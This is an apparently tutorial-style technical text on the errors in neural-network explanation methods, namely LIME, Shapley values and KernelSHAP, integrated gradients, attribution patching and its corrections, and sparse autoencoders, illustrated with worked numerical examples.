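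Let G be 1 if the generator has failed and 0 if it is working, and let B be the same for the backup. The network correctly predicts failure as f = G × B. The generator and backup fail independently, each with probability 0.1. In the machine whose prediction is to be explained, both have failed, so f = 1.

Suppose an analyst fits a linear model to typical machines without any distance weights. Because G and B are independent, the slope for G is its covariance with the output divided by its variance:

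$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Gf] - \mathbb{E}[G]\,\mathbb{E}[f]}{\text{Var}(G)} = \frac{0.01 - 0.1 \times 0.01}{0.09} = 0.1$$

The slope for B is the same, and a constant term of −0.01 makes the average prediction right. For the machine with both failures, the linear model therefore predicts −0.01 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19, although the true output is 1. The output has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The linear model accounts for 2 × 0.1² × 0.09 = 0.0018 of this, or about 18%.

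These are exact results for the best linear model, so all of the error is modelling error. The root-mean-square error over all machines looks small, at 0.09, because 81% of them have no failure and the prediction for those is off by only 0.01. On the machine somebody wants to explain, the error is 0.81, nine times as large.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In an explanation, the players are the features and the winnings are the network's output. The calculation needs a value function v(S), which represents the output when only the features in the set S are known. One common definition fixes those features at their values in x and averages the output over values of the other features from a background dataset.

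Now add the features one at a time, in a random order. A feature's marginal contribution is the change in v when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of this change over all orders. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write the value of feature i, out of a set D of d features, as

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

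The factor 1/d gives the same total weight to each possible number of earlier features, and the binomial coefficient divides that weight equally among the sets of each size.

For the machine, v is 0.01 when neither part's state is known, because that is how often machines fail. It is 0.1 when one part is known to have failed, and 1 when both are known to have failed. The generator contributes 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09 if it comes first and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.495. The backup also gets 0.495. The two values add up to 0.99, the difference between this machine's output and the average output.

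Unlike the linear fit, the two Shapley values include the whole effect of the interaction. But a reader can't tell from them that the failures interact, because a network whose output rose by 0.55 with each failure would have the same values.

An exact calculation requires v for all 2^d sets of features, which is over a million for 20 features. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee combined several explanation methods in a framework named SHAP, and proposed KernelSHAP as a cheaper way to estimate the values. It relies on the fact that Shapley values are also the solution of a weighted regression, which minimises

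$$\sum_{0<|S|<d} \mu(S)\left[\beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\beta_i - v(S)\right]^2, \qquad \mu(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The constant β₀ must equal v with no features known, and β₀ plus all the other coefficients must equal v with every feature known. The weights μ are largest for sets that are nearly empty or nearly full. With ten features, a set of one feature has 70 times the weight of a set of five. KernelSHAP samples sets with probabilities proportional to μ and fits the regression to them.

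In the machine example, the only sets in the sum are {G} and {B}, which have equal weights. The coefficients must add up to 0.99, so each is 0.495, as before. These are exactly the Shapley values, even though the regression fits badly. It predicts 0.01 + 0.495 = 0.505 for v({G}), which is really 0.1.

### Sampling error and when to stop

The simplest way to estimate a Shapley value is to draw n random orders and average the feature's marginal contributions. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single contribution. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum of n contributions has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The standard error is the square root:

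$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For the generator, the contribution is 0.09 or 0.9 with equal probability, so σ is 0.405. With 100 orders the standard error is about 0.04, and with 10,000 it is about 0.004. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, or about 0.08 for 100 orders. This assumes that v is known exactly. If the analyst instead picks one random background machine for each order, every contribution is 0 or 1 and σ rises to 0.5.

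KernelSHAP is harder to analyse because the random choice of sets affects the regression in more than one place. Covert and Lee derived a variant that is provably unbiased and whose variance falls as 1/n. They could not prove the same for the original, but in their experiments its variance also fell at that rate. When they explained one prediction of income from census data 250 times, nearly all of the original's error came from variance rather than bias. The original's error bars have less theoretical support, but people have good reason to use it, because the unbiased variant needed at least 20 times as many samples for the same accuracy on each of four datasets.

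To estimate the variance of the original, Covert and Lee compute several independent estimates from m samples each while the main run accumulates n samples. They then scale the result:

$$\text{Cov}(\hat\beta_n) \approx \frac{m}{n}\,\text{Cov}(\hat\beta_m)$$

The run stops when the largest standard deviation is a small enough fraction t of the gap between the largest and smallest Shapley values:

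$$\max_i\, \text{sd}(\hat\beta_i) < t\,\left(\max_i \hat\beta_i - \min_i \hat\beta_i\right)$$

Covert and Lee suggest t = 0.01. The rule also lets the user forecast how many samples a run will need. If the standard deviation is three times too large, the run needs nine times as many samples as it has used so far. In their tests, the forecasts were somewhat too high at first and improved as the run went on.

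If the machine had a third part with no effect on failure, that part's Shapley value would be zero, so the gap would be 0.495 and the standard error would have to be below 0.00495. Reaching that by averaging over random orders would take about 6,700 orders. Without the third part, the rule doesn't work, because the generator and the backup have equal Shapley values and the true gap is zero.

Covert and Lee also reduced the error by pairing each sampled set with its complement, the set of all the other features. Paired sampling made the original KernelSHAP nine times as fast on average. In the two-part machine, {G} and {B} are complements, so one pair gives the exact answer.

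The R package *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the stopping rule to explain many predictions at once. It divides the largest standard deviation by the gap for each prediction, and stops when the median of these ratios is below the threshold, so the ratio may still be above the threshold for nearly half of the predictions. The standard deviations come from bootstrapping, which resamples the sets already drawn and recalculates the result.

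Jullum and colleagues demonstrate the package on a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals from seven features, which form 128 possible sets. After 40 sets, the estimated contribution of temperature for one day was −585 rentals, with a standard deviation of 419. A reader who saw only the −585 would probably trust it far too much. When they continued the run with a threshold of 0.02, it stopped after 90 sets at a ratio of 0.019.

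### Newer estimators

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, showed that KernelSHAP and several seemingly different estimators have the same kind of leading error. After m evaluations of v, the mean squared error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{m}\,\text{Var}\left[\gamma(S)\,\{v(S) - h(S)\}\right]$$

where γ(S) is a weight that depends on how the sets are sampled and h is a simple stand-in for v. In KernelSHAP, h is the additive model from the regression. This explains what the poor fit in the machine example costs. Interactions make v differ from h and so increase the sampling error, but more samples remove it. In LIME, the error from a missed interaction is permanent.

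Liu and colleagues' method, EASE, uses a pilot sample to choose h and the sampling probabilities so that this variance is small. It had a lower error than existing estimators for the same number of evaluations. The approximation holds once m exceeds the number of features by a factor that grows slowly with that number, so it may be unreliable for very short runs. RegressionMSR, which *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) uses to study confounding in causal inference, takes a similar approach. It fits a proxy model to the sampled values, calculates the proxy's Shapley values and then corrects for the difference between the proxy and v.

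Other researchers have focused on computing time. *SIM-Shapley* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) updates a running estimate with small batches of sets and uses a stopping rule much like Covert and Lee's. It took up to 85% less time than existing methods. Its global explanations had correlations of 0.95 or more with those of the slower method, although highly correlated values can still differ in size. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) avoids drawing the same set twice. The variance therefore reaches zero when every set has been evaluated and no sampling error remains, whereas the formula σ/√n would still give a positive error.

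Some users need only a ranking. For example, a US lender that rejects an application must give the applicant the main reasons. Kariyappa and colleagues therefore stop sampling when the confidence intervals of the top few features no longer overlap those of the rest by more than a set tolerance. On average, this took about a fifth as many samples as sampling until every interval is narrow.

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) develops confidence intervals for the average size of a feature's Shapley value across a population, to learn about the process that generated the data. These intervals measure uncertainty about that process, so they can be wide when data are scarce, even if the analyst knows exactly what a particular network computes.

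### Credible intervals for LIME

Slack and colleagues put error bars on LIME by treating its linear fit as a statistical model:

$$f(z) = \phi^\top z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\ \sigma^2/\pi(z)\right)$$

The error ε has a normal distribution that is wider for perturbations far from x. Bayesian statistics then gives a probability distribution for each coefficient, and a 95% credible interval is a range that contains the coefficient with 95% probability if the model is right. This method is called BayesLIME, and the version with KernelSHAP's weights is called BayesSHAP. Their best estimates are the same as those of ordinary LIME and KernelSHAP.

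The intervals can prevent mistakes. For a defendant in COMPAS, a dataset on people who might be rearrested, LIME gave contradictory results with 100 and with 2,000 perturbations. The intervals overlapped too much at 100 to show clearly which feature was most important, but at 2,000 one feature clearly was. The number of perturbations needed also varied widely between inputs, ranging from 200 to 20,000 for images of the handwritten digit 4 at the stricter levels of certainty.

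To check the calibration, Slack and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 perturbations and counted how often they contained the "true" coefficients. Across two tabular datasets and eleven image classes, the share ranged from 91.4% to 97.2% for BayesLIME and from 87.9% to 98.4% for BayesSHAP. These intervals were better calibrated than those of most physical measurements in Bailey's study, but the test was much easier because the true coefficients came from the same method with 10,000 perturbations. The test therefore could not detect any error that does not shrink with more perturbations.

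BayesLIME gives some information about modelling error. Slack and colleagues show that as the number of perturbations grows, the coefficients' intervals shrink towards zero width and the error term ε converges to the linear model's misfit, but this misfit is an average over the neighbourhood. In the unweighted fit to the machine, the intervals would narrow around slopes of 0.1 and the error term would converge to a standard deviation of 0.09. On the machine with both failures, the linear model's error is nine standard deviations, which would be practically impossible under a normal distribution.

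### Errors outside the intervals

#### The width of the neighbourhood

The slope of 0.1 came from a fit without distance weights. Suppose instead that the analyst multiplies the weight of a machine by a for each part whose state differs from the machine being explained. Failed parts then have a relative weight of 0.1 and working parts 0.9a, so the weighted data look like a population in which each part fails with probability

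$$p = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9a}$$

The calculation is otherwise unchanged and gives each part a slope of p.

| Weight factor a | Slope for each part | Prediction when both have failed | Weighted variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 96% |

Each row gives the exact answer for its neighbourhood, and with enough samples a credible interval around one slope would exclude the other two. The linear model in the last row looks best only near the machine with both failures. For a machine with nothing wrong, it predicts an output of −0.84.

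A standard measure of such errors is neighbourhood fidelity, which Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, write as

$$\text{NF} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\left[\left(f(x') - g_x(x')\right)^2\right]$$

where $g_x$ is the explanation for x and $N_x$ is the distribution of inputs around it. Despite the name, a lower value is better. A wide neighbourhood usually raises it, because the explanation has to extrapolate further. But some methods fit their explanations to a limited set of real examples, instead of generating as many perturbations as they need. For these, Li and colleagues found that wider neighbourhoods made the error on the examples a better guide to the error on new data. They also warn that adding independent noise to each feature can produce inputs that have little to do with the network's task, and that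 fitting those inputs can make the explanation worse on realistic ones.

#### The baseline

Shapley values depend on the baseline used to replace missing features. If the baseline is a machine with both parts working, the generator and the backup get 0.5 each. If the backup has already failed in the baseline, the generator gets 1 and the backup gets 0, because the machine being explained differs from the baseline only in the generator's failure. The earlier figure is an average over such baselines. In the background data, 81% of machines have no failure and 9% have lost only the backup. In the remaining 10%, the generator has already failed, so it gets 0. The generator's average is therefore 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.495.

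Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this dependence is a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the only correct one. The baseline determines which question the attribution answers. For example, somebody who knew that the backup was broken would reasonably blame the generator. A confidence interval for 0.495 is therefore of little use to a reader who does not know the baseline.

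#### Independent features

Most SHAP software draws the missing features from the background data without regard to the known ones. For related features, this creates impossible inputs. Faculty gives the example of a 17-year-old with a doctorate who is both married and single. Jullum and colleagues call the results marginal Shapley values. Conditional Shapley values instead draw the missing features from the distribution they have when the known ones take their actual values:

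$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of missing features. The two definitions agree if all features are independent but can differ greatly otherwise. Suppose a network predicts failure from the generator alone, so that f = G, and the data include a warning light that is on exactly when the generator has failed. For a failed generator, the marginal values are 0.9 for the generator and 0 for the light. The conditional values are both 0.45, because each feature determines the other.

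Researchers disagree about whether conditional or marginal values are better. Jullum and colleagues favour conditional values because marginal ones depend on the network's behaviour for input combinations absent from its training data. Faculty came to a similar view after comparing the two on census data. When independence was assumed, marital status seemed much more important than the closely related relationship status, but without that assumption they were equally important. However, the conditional values in the example give half the credit to a light that the network ignores, which would mislead an engineer who wanted to know what the network computes. Sarpong and Commey recommend using marginal values by default for tree-based models of tabular data, and discussing conditional values where the correlation is meaningful.

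Conditional Shapley values have an additional error because the conditional distribution is usually unknown and has to be estimated. The shapr package offers several ways to estimate it and scores each by the mean squared difference between the network's output and the estimated v(S). The scores can rank these methods, but they can't be used to measure how far the best estimate is from the true v(S), because the lowest achievable score is unknown. The standard deviations that the package prints include only the error from sampling sets, not the error from estimating the conditional distribution.

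Designers can also use impossible inputs to deceive auditors. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a designer trains a model to discriminate against real people but to behave fairly on the artificial inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate. The explanations then don't reveal the discrimination, which is one reason why it is difficult to audit a model through local explanations.

### The "no free lunch" theorem

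In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed that eight popular methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, all fit a linear model to the network around an input. They differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure error (the loss). LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on and off and minimise a squared error, but they weight the resulting inputs differently. Several gradient-based methods instead add a little random noise to the input and match the linear model's slopes to the network's.

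Their theorem uses the distance d between the network f and a class of simple explanations 𝒢, such as all linear models. This is the smallest worst-case loss that any explanation in the class can achieve:

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \max_{x}\ \ell(f, g, x)$$

However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its maximum loss is at least d in some other neighbourhood. By definition, every explanation in the class has a loss of at least d on some input, so its maximum loss is at least d in any neighbourhood that contains this input.

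We can work out d for the machine by hand. Any linear model g satisfies g(1,1) + g(0,0) = g(1,0) + g(0,1). For the network, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. The sizes of g's errors on the four possible machines must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one error is 0.25 or more. The unweighted fit has its largest error on the machine with both failures, and the narrowest fit in the table has its largest error on the machine with no failures.

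The theorem does not limit how well an explanation can perform in the neighbourhood it was built for, and the neighbourhood where it fails may be of no practical interest. A search for the best method is therefore futile until the user specifies a neighbourhood. The best explanation is then the one that minimises the chosen loss there. A lender who wants to tell applicants how a slightly higher income would affect the decision needs a different neighbourhood from one who wants to know what would happen if income were missing from the form.

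Han and colleagues add another criterion for choosing a method, which is that the explanation should recover the network if the network is linear. LIME and KernelSHAP meet this criterion for features that are either on or off. For continuous features, they return each weight multiplied by the input, so a weight of 2 and an input of 3 give 6. Han and colleagues count this as a failure, although 6 is the feature's correct contribution relative to zero. A more serious problem is that switching a feature on and off can miss how the output changes in between. If f(x) = sin x and the input is π, the output is zero whether the feature is on or off, so the feature seems to have no effect. Han and colleagues therefore recommend gradient-based methods or C-LIME, a variant of LIME that adds continuous noise, for continuous data. They found none of the eight methods suitable for features with several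 discrete values.

They also tested the methods on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. For 100 predictions, they altered the features that each explanation ranked as least important, which should barely change the output if the ranking is good. When they set those features to zero, LIME and KernelSHAP were among the best methods, but when they added random noise instead, two gradient-based methods did best. Which methods did best therefore depended on the test, a problem that tests against known answers are meant to avoid.

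Unsurprisingly, different methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. They suggest first checking that the methods explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their value functions and baselines, and then measuring each method's sampling and numerical error against a longer run. Researchers should report that the methods disagree only if the definitions match and those errors are too small to explain the difference.

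## Error in gradient-based attributions

LIME and KernelSHAP explain a network using only its outputs on altered inputs. Anyone who has the network's weights can also compute its gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input feature. One backward pass gives all the slopes, so gradient-based attributions usually take much less compute. They need no random draws, so they have no sampling error for a single input. Their main error comes from treating a nonlinear function as linear.

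### Gradient times input

A first-order Taylor approximation replaces a function with a straight line, or a flat plane, that has the same slope at the input x:

$$f(x) - f(x') \approx \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here x′ is the baseline, and each term of the sum is one feature's attribution. With a baseline of zero, the attribution is the gradient times the input.

The function f(x) = x³ has slope 3x². At x = 1 the slope is 3, so gradient times input gives 3. But the output rises by only 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, because the curve is much flatter over most of that range than at x = 1.

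Gradients can also miss an effect completely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets an attribution of zero, although moving it from 0 to 2 changes the output by 1.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

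$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example that flattens out, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the right answer, 1.

Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′). This is because, by the chain rule, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ over the features as α goes from 0 to 1. The integral of that rate is the total change in the output, and each attribution is the integral of one term of the sum.

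A computer approximates the integral by a sum over a finite number of steps, which introduces a numerical error. The midpoint rule takes the gradient in the middle of each step, while the formula in the 2017 paper takes it at the far end. For x³ from 0 to 1, where the right answer is 1, the two rules give these results:

| Steps | Midpoint rule | Far-end rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.984 | 1.406 |
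| 8 | 0.996 | 1.195 |
| 16 | 0.999 | 1.096 |

The error of the midpoint rule falls from 1/64 with 4 steps to 1/256 with 8, a fourfold drop, so the observed order is 2. Richardson extrapolation then adds a third of the change between the two estimates to the 8-step estimate, which gives 0.99609 + 0.01172/3 = 1. This answer is exact because the midpoint error for this curve is exactly proportional to the square of the step size.

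Doubling the number of steps only about halves the error of the far-end rule, so its order is 1. The rule needs 31 steps to come within 5% of the right answer, while the midpoint rule needs 3. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which adapts the method to features that influence one another, reports the same halving in its tests.

Completeness lets developers check the numerical error of integrated gradients. The attributions should sum to f(x) − f(x′), which takes two runs of the network to compute, one on the input x and one on the baseline x′. The difference between this value and the actual sum is the completeness residual. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, and advised developers to check the sum and add steps if the residual was too large. They used up to 1,000 steps for a translation network because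 it was highly nonlinear. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 steps for three families of language models, but 1,000 for Qwen, which converged more slowly.

### Errors that cancel in the sum

A small residual does not prove that the individual attributions are accurate, because their errors can cancel. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the residual equals the numerical error of the integral for all the features together.

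For f(x, y) = x³ − y³ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the correct integrated gradients are 1 for x and −1 for y. The output is the same at both points. Gradient times input gives 3 and −3, each three times the correct value, but the residual is zero because the attributions still add up to the change in output. The far-end rule with 4 steps gives 1.406 and −1.406, again with no residual. In this example, a user who added steps only until the residual was small would stop after one step.

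A better test is to recompute each attribution with more steps and measure how much it changes. *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) applies both checks to predictions for porous crystals. It counts a score as stable if doubling the steps changes it by no more than 5% plus 0.0001 eV, where the fixed 0.0001 eV matters for scores close to zero. For one of its networks, going from 256 to 512 steps cut the 95th percentile of the residual from 3.7% to 0.5%. Even then, about 0.8% of the materials had a residual above 5%, so a low average residual doesn't rule out large residuals for a few materials.

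*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides a prediction among paths through the network and measures the error of each path's contribution against its value at 512 steps. On images of the digit 3, the sum of the contributions was within 1% of the true change at the smallest number of steps tested. With 64 steps, the errors of individual contributions were at most a hundredth of a typical contribution.

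### The choice of baseline and path

More steps bring the sum closer to the integral, but the integral itself depends on the choice of baseline. With a black image as the baseline, for example, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if the network relies on that pixel being dark. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and for which the network's output is near zero. They acknowledge that an image of random noise also carries no signal, and it would give different attributions.

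The attributions also depend on the path of integration. For f = x₁x₂, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each feature 1/2. If x₁ rises to 1 before x₂ starts to rise, the output changes only while x₂ is rising, so x₂ gets 1 and x₁ gets 0. Both results satisfy completeness. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that changing the path preserves the standard axioms except possibly symmetry, which requires that interchangeable features with equal values get equal credit.

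Symmetry is the main argument for the straight-line path, because no other single path always satisfies it. But Sarpong and Commey point out that the proofs singling out integrated gradients assume the class of methods and the path in advance. Averaging over several paths can also preserve symmetry, as the Shapley value does. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ because it is smaller along the whole line, while Shapley values give each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

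On some paths the integral is not well defined. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that the gradient may not exist everywhere in networks that use ReLU or maximum functions. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the two features are equal there. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) learns its paths from data and reports the completeness residual, which shrinks with smaller steps. It separately reports how much the attributions vary between independently trained paths, because a small change of path can alter the ranking of features.

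### Attribution patching

The same approximation is useful inside a network because activation patching, which swaps in an activation from another run, needs a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Let a be a component's activation in the original run, a + δ its activation in the other run, and M the output score of interest. The exact effect Δ and its estimate are

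$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

The estimate is again a first-order Taylor approximation. If M = a³ and the patch changes a from 1 to 0, the estimate is −3 and the exact effect is −1. If the patch instead changes a from 0 to 1, the estimate is 0 because the slope at the start is zero, but the exact effect is 1.

Underestimates are the more serious problem in practice. Researchers usually patch the highest-ranked components exactly, which exposes overestimates, but they may never check an important component with a low estimate. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of these underestimates.

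The first source of error is saturated attention. When only one position's attention score varies, its attention weight follows an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) that is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a patch moves the input of this curve from 5 to −5. The weight falls from 0.993 to 0.007, but the slope at 5 is only 0.0066, so the linear estimate of the fall is 0.066, about 15 times too small. The improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the linear approximation only for the rest of the network. This adds less computation than two forward passes.

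The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives −0.99, which reduces the estimated total to 0.01. AtP\* disrupts the cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This requires one backward pass per layer.

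### A limit on missed components

AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also developed a diagnostic that limits how important the missed ones can be.

1. Set aside the components with the highest estimates, for example the top 1,024.
2. Patch many random subsets of the remaining components, changing all the members of a subset together.
3. For each remaining component, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets that contain it.
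4. Find the smallest threshold θ for which a statistical test rejects, for every remaining component, the hypothesis that its effect is at least θ.

The result is a statement such as "with 99% confidence, no missed component has an effect above θ". Testing more subsets can lower θ toward the largest effect that was actually missed. The test assumes that the effects in a subset are roughly additive and close to normally distributed, so it gives a confidence limit rather than a guaranteed bound.

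### Changing the gradient

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older method uses special rules to pass the output backward through the network. For example, layer normalization divides activations by a measure of their size, and RelP treats that divisor as a constant, which makes the step linear.

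They compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching on 100 prompts for indirect object identification (IOI), a standard task in which the network completes text such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The table gives each method's correlation with exact patching, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Network | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
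|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP was far better for MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models, but its agreement on Qwen2-7B was only moderate. Even with a correlation of 1, every estimate could be three times too large, as in the cubic example.

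*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduces GIM, which modifies the gradient to account for attention positions that can compensate for each other. Suppose an attention head gives two positions weights of 0.5 each, and both carry the same information. Removing both would change the output, but removing either one shifts its weight to the other, so the output stays the same and the gradient for each score is close to zero. GIM flattens the attention weights during the backward pass to approximate the effect of removing both.

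GIM also corrects double counting. If a query is 4X and a key is 5X, their product is 20X², which is 180 at X = 3. The gradient at that point is 120, so gradient times input gives 360. GIM divides by two, which is right if X affects the query and the key equally. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that it is too coarse for a component that mostly affects one of them. (Integrated gradients with a single midpoint step would also give 180.)

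### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series, which accounts for curvature:

$$\hat\Delta_2 = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. For large patches, dividing δ into K equal sub-steps and applying the correction at each one makes the remaining error fall as 1/K². In the cubic example, the exact effect of patching a from 1 to 0 is −1. The estimate is −3 + 3 = 0 with one step, −0.75 with two and −0.96 with five.

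The next table gives their average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Network and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

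On Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. On factual recall, even five steps barely reduced the error. GIM had a larger error than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, but this comparison used the effects of single components, which GIM is not designed to estimate.

Zhang and Wang also use the correction to flag doubtful estimates. Their reliability score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. In the cubic example the score is 3/3 = 1, high enough to flag the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest exact effect on the IOI task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. Its score was 1.32, and the correction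 moved it up to 12th. Such misrankings can change which components end up in a circuit, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) found that noise from gradient-based estimates makes circuits less stable.

A serious drawback of the correction is the amount of compute it needs. It takes one forward and two backward passes for each component, while patching that component exactly takes a single forward pass once the activations are saved. By that count, exact patching is the better way to check a particular component.

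### Correcting estimates with exact measurements

Some exact measurements are needed because good agreement on one network may not carry over to another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching in two networks that control robots. The correlation between the two methods was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, where it was not statistically significant.

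Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, also use exact measurements of some components to correct the estimates for others. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on the fact that many components' errors on a prompt have the same sign. It measures a small sample of components exactly, takes the median error and adds it to every estimate it has not checked. It uses the rest of the measurement budget to measure the components with the largest estimates exactly.

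With 256 exact measurements per layer on Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had 17% to 26% less error than a method that used the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. Guided-AP's total absolute error was about 1% of the total absolute effect. It was also more accurate than the second-order correction and integrated gradients at the settings tested.

The sample has to represent the unmeasured components. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the correction made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

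A second version of Guided-AP learns each component's average error from earlier prompts and uses it to correct the component's average effect on new ones. This cut the error by 75% to 79% on factual completion in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% on the IOI task in Qwen2.5-7B. Selection bias is the likely cause, because the method had measured each component mainly on prompts where its estimated effect was large.

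## Error when part of the network is replaced by a readable substitute

Attribution patching gives scores to neurons and attention heads, but a high score is of limited use if nobody can tell what the neuron responds to. Researchers therefore train SAEs and transcoders, whose features are usually easier to read, and use them in place of part of the network. They can compute the exact error on any input by subtracting the substitute's output from the true activations. It is much harder to find out how much that error matters, and whether a substitute with a small error works the same way as the part it replaced.

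### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a list of activations x into feature strengths z, and a decoder, which adds up one fixed vector per feature in proportion to those strengths. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the common version as

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

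Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

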